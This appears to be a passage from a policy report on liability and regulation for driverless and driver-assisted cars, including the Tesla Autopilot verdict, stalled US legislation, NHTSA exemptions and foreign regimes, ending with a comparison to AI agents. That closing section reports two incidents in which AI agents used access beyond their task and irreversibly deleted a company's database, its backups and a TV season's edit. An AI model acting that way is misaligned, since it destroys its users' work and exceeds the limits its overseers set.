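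Tesla and the Chamber warn that the verdict will discourage carmakers from offering new safety technology. They have a point, because a company that sold McGee a car without steering software would probably not have faced this claim. But a carmaker could also protect itself by letting the software run only on the roads it was designed for, which is what the plaintiffs wanted.

The punitive damages are more likely to be overturned than the finding of liability. They require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which Florida courts compare to manslaughter. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, points out that Tesla had followed industry standards and tried to reduce misuse, and that the jury put most of the blame on someone else. In 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot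 case, *Tesla v. Banner*. Federal judges must follow state law in a case like this, so the plaintiffs will have to show how their evidence differs from the evidence in *Banner*. McGee's 23 shut-offs may help them, because they suggest that Tesla had data on his misuse and let him continue.

Even if the punitive award survives, the court could reduce it. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensation, so the limit depends on whether the court counts all the compensation or only Tesla's share. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, which would leave the award untouched. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would cut the total Tesla owes to roughly $170 million. Tesla also argues that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio, which would cut the total to about $85 million.

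The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also back Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending that summer, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

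### What settlements keep out of view

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. Judges had dismissed many similar cases, and Tesla had settled others before trial.

Tesla settled another lawsuit in September 2026, on confidential terms. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine at 70 mph on a California motorway. His family alleged that Tesla and Elon Musk had misled him about what Autopilot could do. Tesla argued that Mendoza had ignored its warnings. The judge found the name "plausibly misleading" and cleared the case for a jury, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

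A settlement can be the right choice for a family because it brings money sooner and removes the risk of losing, whereas the Benavides case is still under appeal more than seven years after the crash. But a settlement also means no jury decides whether the design was defective, and the company's records usually stay private. The public knows about McGee's 23 shut-offs because the Benavides case went far enough for a judge to describe them in an order.

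The case also showed how hard it can be to get those records. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate", Electrek reports. Tesla called its failure to produce the data a mistake, and has pointed out that Bloom had earlier rejected a claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Either way, the plaintiffs needed an outside expert to recover data from the defendant's own product, which few people with minor injuries could afford.

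Families also cannot rely on government investigators' reports to prove their case. Bloom ruled before the trial that federal law bars NTSB reports, including their factual sections, from civil lawsuits, according to a summary by the legal database Midpage. The plaintiffs had to establish such facts with their own evidence.

The fatal house crash in Texas may be the next test of who pays. The victim's family sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB's finding that the driver had floored the accelerator will make Tesla's share of the fault harder to prove. McGee had also pressed his accelerator, but by no more than 20%, and Autopilot kept steering.

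### Who counts as the driver

Several states have changed the legal definition of a driver in different ways. Texas's 2017 law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, but only for traffic law. Florida made the system itself the operator in 2019. Georgia's definition covers the person who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move. These laws remove the assumption that somebody must be behind the wheel, but they don't necessarily decide who compensates a victim. Software has no money or insurance, so a victim in Florida still needs a legal basis for claiming compensation from a company or an owner.

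Since 2016, Michigan has required a carmaker that runs an automated fleet under the state's programme to accept liability for each incident in which its system is at fault. This rule establishes who pays, but a court would still have to decide what it means for software to be at fault. Widen and Koopman's standard is meant to answer that question. In Britain's scheme, the insurer instead pays the victim first.

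Some manufacturers have offered to accept liability. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, and Mercedes-Benz has said it would take responsibility for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, when the owner uses it properly. These promises are easier to make for a system that drives only in limited conditions, and a press statement doesn't create a contract with an injured pedestrian. Still, they weaken the claim that no carmaker could stay in business if it were liable for its software. Tesla, by contrast, tells drivers using its Level 2 systems that they remain responsible.

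Passengers and pedestrians hurt by robotaxis are in a better position than Benavides Leon's family was, because one company usually owns the car, runs the software and holds the data. Cruise had no supervising driver to blame when its car dragged a woman, and it settled with her, reportedly for at least $8 million, even though a hit-and-run driver had struck her first.

The question of who pays is partly settled. Courts can make a manufacturer pay for a supervised system whose design encourages misuse, but the first federal verdict came more than nine years after the first known Autopilot death, and the appeals court could still overturn it. There is no evidence yet that the verdict has changed how carmakers design their systems, and Tesla had already made Autopilot stricter under pressure from NHTSA. The largest gap is for people with modest injuries. They may have a good claim if a careless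 human driver injures them, but if software makes the same mistake, they can't afford to prove that it was defective.

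## Why is there still no US standard for how a driverless car must drive?

NHTSA has never issued a federal standard for how well driving software must drive, though one would make it easier for people injured by the software to prove a defect. Its standards still deal with equipment and crash protection, so a car can meet every federal standard and still drive past a stopped school bus. The brake standard, for example, limits how far a car may travel after the brakes come on. NHTSA wrote in June 2026 that whether the software applies the brakes at the right moment is "an independent question" (quoted in *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, a 2026 review by the law firm Covington).

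### Why a driving standard is hard to write

Federal law requires safety standards to use objective terms, and courts enforce this strictly, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Self-certification depends on such terms, because a carmaker can't honestly declare that a car complies without a way to find out beforehand whether the car would pass. Stopping distance is easy to test objectively, since a tester can drive at a set speed, brake and measure how far the car travels.

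Good driving is much harder to measure. A rule that software must respond "appropriately" to cyclists leaves too much open to dispute. A scripted test avoids that problem, but makers can tune their software to it, and a car that brakes for a dummy on a dry track may still fail to brake for a real cyclist at dusk.

Regulators could still test much of what matters, as Liu and colleagues did with Autoware.Universe. NHTSA already judges particular driving skills, but only after crashes. In May 2026 it opened an investigation of Avride, whose automated cars had crashed in Texas. Covington quotes the agency as saying that the crashes involved the system's "competence" at changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, or responding to stationary objects partly blocking the lane. Regulators could test each of these skills before release.

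NHTSA has been consulting on the problem for years. In *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), it asked how to test cars without manual controls against its existing standards. In *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), it invited comments on how to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of the driving itself.

In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed a voluntary programme of federal evaluation and oversight. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Comments from companies had suggested that few would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary scheme was too weak. Both criticisms were fair, since the companies most willing to volunteer probably need the least supervision.

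### Congress and the fight over state law

Congress could have ordered NHTSA to write a standard, and it came close to passing a law on automated cars in 2017. The House unanimously passed the SELF DRIVE Act that year, which would have stopped states and cities from placing "unreasonable restrictions" on the cars. A Senate committee unanimously approved a counterpart, the AV START Act, but the full Senate never voted on it.

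Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* attributes the failure largely to pre-emption. Senator Dianne Feinstein led the opposition. She and four other Democratic senators also objected that the bill would exempt cars from existing standards without setting deadlines for new ones. Trial lawyers worried that companies would force injured customers into private arbitration. A revised draft in December 2018 added deadlines and clarified the provisions on pre-emption and liability, but Feinstein and two of her allies still opposed it, and the bill did not pass. A second SELF DRIVE Act, in 2021, did not get out of committee.

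Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a draft of the third version in January 2026. It has three main parts:

- **A safety case.** Each maker would have to prepare one for every version of its driving software and give it to NHTSA on request. It would cover skills such as detecting school buses and emergency vehicles. The maker would certify that it had completed the safety case, and NHTSA would not approve it in advance.
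- **A national data repository.** Makers would report serious crashes and, for at least five years, the miles their systems had driven each quarter.
- **Pre-emption.** States could not prohibit the sale of an automated car if its maker had developed a safety case.

A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on 10 February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill, but predicted that Congress would eventually agree on a law.

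The bill would not have created a driving standard. As Sidley points out, it would have let NHTSA set objective requirements for what a safety case must contain, but would not have required objective rules on how well the car must perform. NHTSA and a maker could have disagreed about whether a safety case was convincing, with no agreed test to settle it. The bill also left out Level 2 systems, which the NTSB separately asked NHTSA to regulate in March 2026 after investigating two fatal crashes.

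The mileage reports would have been the most useful part, because outsiders could then calculate crash rates for every company, not just Waymo.

### Should federal law displace state rules?

Supporters say differing state laws slow a technology that could save lives. An Alliance for Automotive Innovation executive told Congress that national standards were the best way for America to lead the industry. Tesla and Honda endorsed the bill (Briceno, Fox News). Representative Gus Bilirakis, the subcommittee's chair, stressed that automated cars could reduce human error (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026).

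Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, made the opposing case in his House testimony, *Examining Legislative Options to Strengthen Motor Vehicle Safety* (Brooks, 2026). Pre-emption normally protects a federal standard from conflicting state rules, but this bill would displace state rules without a federal standard to replace them. Brooks compared the safety case to a quiz that makers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in".

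NHTSA could demand the safety case, so "never" is an exaggeration. But the agency would have to know when to ask, and a maker could start selling its cars before anyone in government had read the safety case.

It is less clear how much power states would keep. Brooks thought the draft threatened traffic law, insurance rules and even negligence claims. Sidley read the draft more narrowly because it listed making, selling and importing cars but not driving them, so a state might still be able to revoke an operating permit. Sidley's reading fits the text better, but companies would have a strong incentive to challenge it in court.

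The argument against a patchwork of state rules is persuasive for trucks, which may cross several states in a day, and for equipment, since nobody wants 50 different rules on brake pedals. It is weak for robotaxis, which serve particular cities and, as the Eno Center for Transportation notes, have spread without a federal law. States have also regulated faster than the federal government, as California's freeway ban on Waymo shows. Congress would be unwise to limit the states' power to regulate before NHTSA has a driving standard.

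### Where the bills stand

Driverless trucks have made more progress in Congress than driverless cars. The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for driverless trucks. Makers would have to show, through a safety case, that their trucks perform at least as safely as human-driven ones, a benchmark that the bill for cars lacks. Proving this for fatal crashes could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

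The bill would also require a human on board when a truck carries hazardous materials or a school bus carries children. Remote drivers would have to work in the United States, and the time they spent monitoring a truck would count towards legal limits on driving hours. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. Despite the paper's title, the full House had not voted. The protections for drivers' jobs probably helped the bill. It probably also helped that states had less authority to lose, because federal law already overrides many of their rules on truck safety.

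| Bill | Main provision | Furthest stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SELF DRIVE Act (2017) | Limits on state restrictions | Passed the House |
| AV START Act (2017) | Senate counterpart | Approved by a Senate committee |
| SELF DRIVE Act (2021) | Second attempt | Referred to House committees |
| SELF DRIVE Act (2026) | Safety cases, data repository, limits on state bans | Approved by a House subcommittee, 12–11 |
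| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (2026) | Faster decisions on exemptions | Approved by a House committee |
| BUILD America 250 Act (2026) | Safety standard for driverless trucks | Approved by a House committee, 62–2 |

None of these bills is law. In June 2026 the committee responsible for the new SELF DRIVE Act still had no bipartisan agreement on it, and the bill does not appear to have advanced since. By early November the full House had not debated the BUILD America 250 Act and had fewer than 20 working days left in the session, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so supporters will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control the House, and Rick Larsen, who is likely to lead its transport committee, wants to begin from the BUILD text. Davis's advocacy group wants him to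 abandon it.

### Exemptions as a substitute for a standard

Before exempting a car that lacks required equipment, NHTSA must invite public comments and decide whether the exemption serves the public interest. Applicants seeking exemptions for automated cars usually argue that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies, or that the exemption would help them develop a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle.

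Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in September 2025 to run a commercial service with cars that have no manual controls and don't meet parts of eight standards. More than a hundred people and organisations commented, including groups representing disabled people, which supported the application, and labour unions, which criticised it. NHTSA approved a limited service ten months later, in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

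A January draft of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would have raised the cap on exemptions from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000, about 20 times the size of Waymo's fleet. Brooks also objected that the draft would automatically approve any application NHTSA had not decided within a year. That rule would be reckless because NHTSA so often misses its deadlines. The committee may have dropped the increase. Covington's June summary of the bill includes a one-year deadline but no higher cap, and Peters and colleagues found no major provisions on automated vehicles in the version the committee passed.

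NHTSA has meanwhile made exemptions more flexible. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes an approach in which the agency can approve a small, low-speed service first, widen the conditions as the software improves, and change them if safety problems arise. These exemptions are the closest federal equivalent to California's permits, but they apply only to cars that lack required equipment. NHTSA can set conditions on how a Zoox drives because the car has no brake pedal, while a Waymo that keeps its pedals needs no federal exemption, regardless of how its software drives.

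### Removing the equipment rules first

In April 2025 the Department of Transportation announced a new framework for automated vehicles, which aimed to prioritise safety, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and help companies deploy the cars commercially. NHTSA has since moved fastest on removing barriers. In the first half of 2026 it proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from rules on gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and to let makers put the tyre label somewhere other than the "driver's side".

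In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Those vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). The headline is premature because the change was only a proposal. In September, NHTSA said in a comment on Tesla's Cybercab that existing standards would stay in force until it had finished revising them (Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026)).

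Each change is sensible by itself. A car with no driver doesn't need a clear windscreen, and a brake pedal could be a hazard if a passenger stepped on it. But once these requirements are gone, companies like Zoox will no longer need exemptions, so NHTSA will no longer be able to attach conditions to them. If that happens before NHTSA has a driving standard, federal control over how these cars drive will be weaker than it is now. The agency could still order recalls, but only after finding a defect.

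NHTSA plans to write a driving standard. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that NHTSA would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated cars and design tests to measure them. He wanted objective rules, so that a maker could "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complied. Claims Journal reported that officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

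This is the right kind of rule because it would test the driving itself. However, NHTSA will start by asking the public and the industry for comments, as it did in 2020. It can draw on a global technical regulation for automated driving that a United Nations body approved in June 2026 with American support. That regulation has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

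### Can NHTSA finish in time?

The agency has about 30 months from Morrison's interview. In that time it must normally publish a proposal, consider the comments and issue a final rule. It may have to consult again if it makes changes that nobody could have expected. The final rule can't take effect for at least another 30 days.

The target looks optimistic given NHTSA's record. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered the agency to write 22 rules. By 2022 it had issued six, all late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA’s Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). GAO, Congress's audit office, found that NHTSA consistently followed good scheduling practice when reviewing rules but not during the earlier research and drafting.

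Its later figures are better. By December 2024, NHTSA had completed 38 of the 57 rulemakings that Congress required in three transport laws:

| Law | Rulemakings required | Completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 21 | 17 |
| 2015 | 25 | 17 |
| 2021 | 11 | 4 |

The total of 57 comes from NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024), which includes more rules under the first two laws than the earlier tally of 22 did, so the two completion rates are not comparable. NHTSA did speed up, though, issuing 37 final rules in three years, which it attributed partly to extra money from the 2021 law. The December 2024 figures were still the latest official count in August 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

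NHTSA's staff has fallen 30%, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to a reported 554 in January 2026. The administration requested a 6.8% cut to the agency's 2026 budget, and Congress gave it $23 million less than the administration requested. Some members of Congress think NHTSA lacks the resources to write rules on time. A driving standard will need engineers to design and validate tests for software that changes every few weeks, and the same engineers are best qualified to investigate Waymo and Tesla.

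A 2025 executive order adds another hurdle by requiring agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulation. This hurdle is less serious than it sounds, since NHTSA published 14 such actions on 3 June 2026 alone, mostly by deleting obsolete text.

### Tesla's Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, robotaxis without a brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. Tesla did not apply for an exemption and instead certified that the cars met every applicable federal standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit query covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency will consider how far Tesla's certification relied on its decision that some standards did not apply to the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, NHTSA, 2026).

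A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company had to answer under oath. One concerned the brake standard's requirement for "a foot control". Others dealt with mirrors and with turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the cars, since federal law limits when manufacturers can disable required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October.

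Tesla answered, but the public version contains only one sentence, which declares the entire file confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Tesla's legal argument that a car without a pedal satisfies a rule requiring one is hardly a trade secret, though other parts of the file may well be. Zoox made its case in a public process.

Without Tesla's explanation, its position looks weak. NHTSA had already told Google that the brake standard requires a foot control, and the agency would have had little reason in June to propose removing that requirement if it did not apply to driverless cars. Tesla has a stronger case on the steering wheel, because Morrison has said that federal standards refer to one only indirectly.

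Tesla could have put 1,000 cars on the road under an exemption. By certifying the cars itself, it avoided the application, the public comments and any conditions NHTSA might have set. If the audit finds that the cars break the standard, Tesla won't be able to fix them with a software update. Cars must meet the rules in force when they are built, so a later rule change would not automatically make the first Cybercabs legal. Still, NHTSA may be reluctant to require pedals in these cars when it is about to allow new cars without them.

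The audit is about the Cybercab's equipment, so Tesla could lose over a missing pedal, and the outcome won't depend on how well the car drives. No federal standard would have required Tesla to show how the car behaves near a school bus before it carried paying passengers.

Companies now routinely put driverless cars into service without a federal driving test. NHTSA asked how to assess the cars' driving in 2020. Six years later, it is rewriting its equipment rules for them but has never required them to pass a driving test. Even the SELF DRIVE Act would have let makers certify their own safety cases. The planned competency rule could change this, but only once it is final and makers have to pass its tests.

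## Did countries that legislated first do better?

Germany and Britain passed laws on automated driving before any company ran a driverless taxi service there, and the European Union (EU) requires a regulator to approve each new type of car before it goes on sale. These places are the closest thing to a control group for the American approach. China falls in between, because its cities required permits for robotaxis but its carmakers sold driver assistance under few specific rules.

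### Britain's authorised company

Britain dealt with compensation first. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the people it injures, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. An injured cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident, but doesn't have to identify a fault in its software.

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised car to have a company that answers for its driving, called an "authorised self-driving entity". If the company breaks its duties, the government can order it to make amends to road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance", according to the law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a phrase quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. This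 is a stricter test than Waymo's published comparison with average drivers.

UK Parliament (2024) made the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", immune from prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself. The user-in-charge must still be fit and qualified to drive, and can lose the immunity by ignoring a request to take over. The immunity would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash, because it doesn't cover cars that a human has to watch.

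The Act also restricts marketing. It reserves certain terms for authorised cars and makes it an offence for companies to imply that a driver may stop paying attention when the law does not allow it (Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*). Government inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame, much as the NTSB does in the United States.

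Very little of the Act applies yet. The part on passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, but without the civil penalties for breaching a permit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The government plans to bring the rest into force in late 2027, more than three years after the Act passed.

Companies can meanwhile apply to run driverless pilots. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a safety case and insurance for every liability. Operators must notify the government of safety incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 30 days. Incidents include traffic violations as well as collisions, whereas NHTSA's order covers only crashes.

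London had no driverless service by the beginning of November 2026. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September, but with a licensed driver in every car. London's transport authority has approved up to 15 of these cars. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in the city had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, and Lyft are testing in the borough of Brent with safety operators and expect to offer public rides in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

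### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany legislated earlier than Britain and put its laws into force. In 2017 it amended its Road Traffic Act to let drivers turn their attention away while a system drives, provided they stay ready to take over. A 2021 amendment allowed driverless cars in approved areas. Each of these cars needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can shut it down remotely or approve a manoeuvre the software proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously.

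German law already required a car's registered keeper, usually its owner, to carry insurance and to pay for injuries without proof of fault. The 2017 amendment kept that rule and doubled the liability cap, to €10 million for deaths and injuries, when an automated system was driving. Since 2021 the keeper of a driverless car has also had to insure the technical supervisor, which would matter after a mistake like the one Waymo's remote assistant made in Austin.

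An operator needs the federal motor authority to approve the car and the state authorities to approve the area. EU rules adopted in 2022 provide for approval of fully automated cars before sale but leave each member state in control of how those cars operate in traffic.

The 2017 law led to Mercedes-Benz selling its Level 3 system in Germany from 2022. The 2021 law has not yet led to a driverless taxi service. London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that nobody had launched one in Europe.

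### How Europe handled Tesla's supervised system

European regulators had leverage over Tesla that NHTSA lacks because they approve vehicle systems before sale. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) did not fit the EU's existing rules, so Tesla applied for an exemption through the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs over 18 months. RDW approved the system for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026, on the basis that the driver remains responsible, and required Tesla to report on it monthly instead of yearly.

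RDW wrote that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it did not explain what would count as relevant. That is about 15 million miles, or 5% of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated cars would have to drive without a death.

The public could not check much of the evidence. RDW, the Dutch regulator, withheld some information as commercially sensitive, and Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla also pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill.

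Other governments were harder to persuade. At a meeting in Brussels in May, Nordic officials questioned the system's speeding, its safety in winter and its name (EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*). The version RDW had approved could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla cut the margin to 10%, tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW had approved the smaller margin by 3 November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

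EU member states are due to vote on 15 December on whether to approve Tesla's assisted driving technology across the EU. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already granted. France and Germany, which both had doubts early on, now support approval (Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026)).

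Tesla offered Germany the new name about six months after the Dutch approval. California's DMV took more than two years after its formal accusations to get rid of the name "Autopilot" alone. Tesla needed European governments' votes before it could sell the software across the EU, but it was already selling it in California.

However, RDW had originally let cars exceed the speed limit by 50%, and it took objections from other countries to correct that. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, has a more basic complaint. It points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that if the exemption passes, the European Commission must propose changes to the general rules on driver assistance. A closed-door vote on one company's product would then shape the rules for every carmaker, and regulation would follow deployment, as it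 did in the United States.

### China's permits and the Xiaomi crash

China's robotaxi services grew under city permits, without a national statute on driverless cars. In August 2022 Baidu received permission to charge for driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, starting with five cars in each city. By 2025 it had more than 1,000 driverless cars. A regulation that applies only in Shenzhen, and also took effect in August 2022, makes the owner or manager of a driverless car pay for harm the car is responsible for. The owner or manager can claim the money back from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

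Chinese carmakers, like Tesla, released driver assistance before it was regulated. They advertised "smart driving" and tested unfinished software on customers' cars. On 29 March 2025, three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance at 116 km/h hit a concrete barrier at a closed section of expressway in Anhui province. By Xiaomi's account, the car warned of an obstacle and the driver took over about a second later, but the car crashed within a few seconds of the warning.

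In mid-April, less than three weeks later, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and restricted public testing of unfinished software. By comparison, the Autopilot recall came seven and a half years after the Williston crash. The ministry can instruct a whole industry at one meeting, which NHTSA can't do. But outsiders have few ways to check whether the carmakers obeyed, because China publishes no equivalent of NHTSA's monthly crash data.

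### The comparison

| | United States | Britain | Germany | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early laws | 2011 (Nevada) | 2018 (insurance), 2024 (driving) | 2017, 2021 | 2022 (Shenzhen) |
| First paid driverless service | 2020 | None by November 2026 | None by October 2026 | 2022 |
| Fleet | 4,488 (Waymo, 2026) | Up to 15 cars, all with drivers | No driverless taxi fleet | Over 1,000 (Baidu, 2025) |
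| Who pays the victim | Depends on state law and the courts | The car's insurer, who can then recover the money | The keeper, through insurance | In Shenzhen, the owner or manager |
| What companies must disclose | Certain crashes, to NHTSA, which publishes part of each report | Crashes and traffic violations in driverless pilots, to the government | Stored driving data, to the federal motor authority on request | Serious crashes in road tests, to local authorities |

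The American state of Nevada legislated first, but its law was mainly about permission to test, whereas the German and British laws also dealt with who pays for a crash.

### Did early law delay the benefits?

Britain offers the strongest case against legislating first. It had no permit for driverless passenger services until May 2026, more than five years after Waymo began selling driverless rides.

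Britain's delay has probably led to few deaths so far. Britain had 1,624 road deaths in 2023, or about 0.5 per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate. At the British rate, there would be between one and two deaths over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo has driven. The London Assembly doubts that a robotaxi fleet would perform as well in London as Waymo's does in American cities, but one that did would have prevented more injuries than deaths. The delay will do more harm if Britain is still waiting when fleets elsewhere are a hundred times larger.

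Germany has allowed driverless cars since 2021, but five years later nobody was selling rides in them. This is weak evidence that law holds companies back. Germany's two-stage approval may have discouraged some applicants, but a company with ready software would have had good reason to apply.

Even in London, the law only partly explains the delay. In the summer of 2026, the trade body techUK predicted that self-driving passenger services would operate in the city that year if the transport authority approved them. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, blamed the delay on infighting at the authority, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall.

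### Did it settle liability cheaply?

Britain and Germany decided who pays when a driverless car injures someone without waiting for a victim to sue, and there is no sign that this drove companies away. The Benavides family, by contrast, is still in court with Tesla. But the European rules have hardly been tested, because so few driverless cars have operated in either country.

The British and German laws would not have changed the Benavides case much either. George McGee was using a Level 2 system, so he would have counted as the driver under both. The family would still have been better off in Britain, because McGee's insurance would have had to cover their injuries without limit. Florida doesn't require most drivers to insure against injuring other people. For victims of crashes involving supervised cars, ordinary insurance law probably matters more than any statute on automation.

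### Why the comparison can't isolate the law

Four countries are too few to separate the effect of law from everything else that differs between them. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and its parent company could fund years of losses. Baidu had a huge home market and cities that wanted robotaxis. European companies had less of either, and London's old, crowded streets are a harder place to start than suburban Phoenix. Companies also influence the law, as when Nevada passed its statute because Google asked for it.

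Comparing the same software under different laws would be a better test. Baidu already operates without drivers in China and plans to operate in London, so this comparison will soon be possible. If its London cars still carry safety operators long after the Act is fully in force, the cause will be either the streets or the permit process, and Baidu's permit applications should help show which.

### Did the latecomers learn from American failures?

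Countries that legislated first did better to some extent. The London Assembly took evidence from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and who questioned the operators' safety claims. The Assembly then urged London's transport authority to demand clear plans for sharing data and working with the emergency services. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* asked European governments why they should adopt a system that American authorities were investigating for running red lights and failing to warn drivers.

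However, the main design of Britain's law was not a reaction to the Cruise collision. The country's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had recommended that design in January 2022, well over a year earlier.

The countries that waited also relied on evidence from the American and Chinese cities that went first. London, for example, could question a San Francisco official about the cars only because San Francisco already had them. Europe is therefore a poor control group, but its reliance on this evidence is a good reason for the countries that go first to publish what they find.

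European governments have been slower to copy that part of the American system. ETSC complains that Europe does not independently investigate crashes involving assisted driving and publish the findings. In the United States, NHTSA at least publishes redacted crash reports.

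## What rules does an AI agent meet at release, and does the comparison with cars hold?

A company that releases an AI agent in the United States today is subject to somewhat more law than Tesla was when it released Autopilot in 2015, but no statute requires the government to approve the product before release. Agents now write and run code, edit files and operate other companies' software through their users' accounts. They often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They need passwords and access keys to do this, which let them do as much damage as a careless employee and do it faster.

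### Two deletions

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus, was working on a routine task at a start-up called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the company's live database, and deleted the database and then the backups. The agent then apologised, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

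PocketOS bore the immediate loss. Blame is harder to assign because Anthropic made the model, a separate company made Cursor, and someone had left a powerful key where the agent could find it.

In October, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition's upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server and nobody was supervising it, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware). The producers lost months of work and had no season to air.

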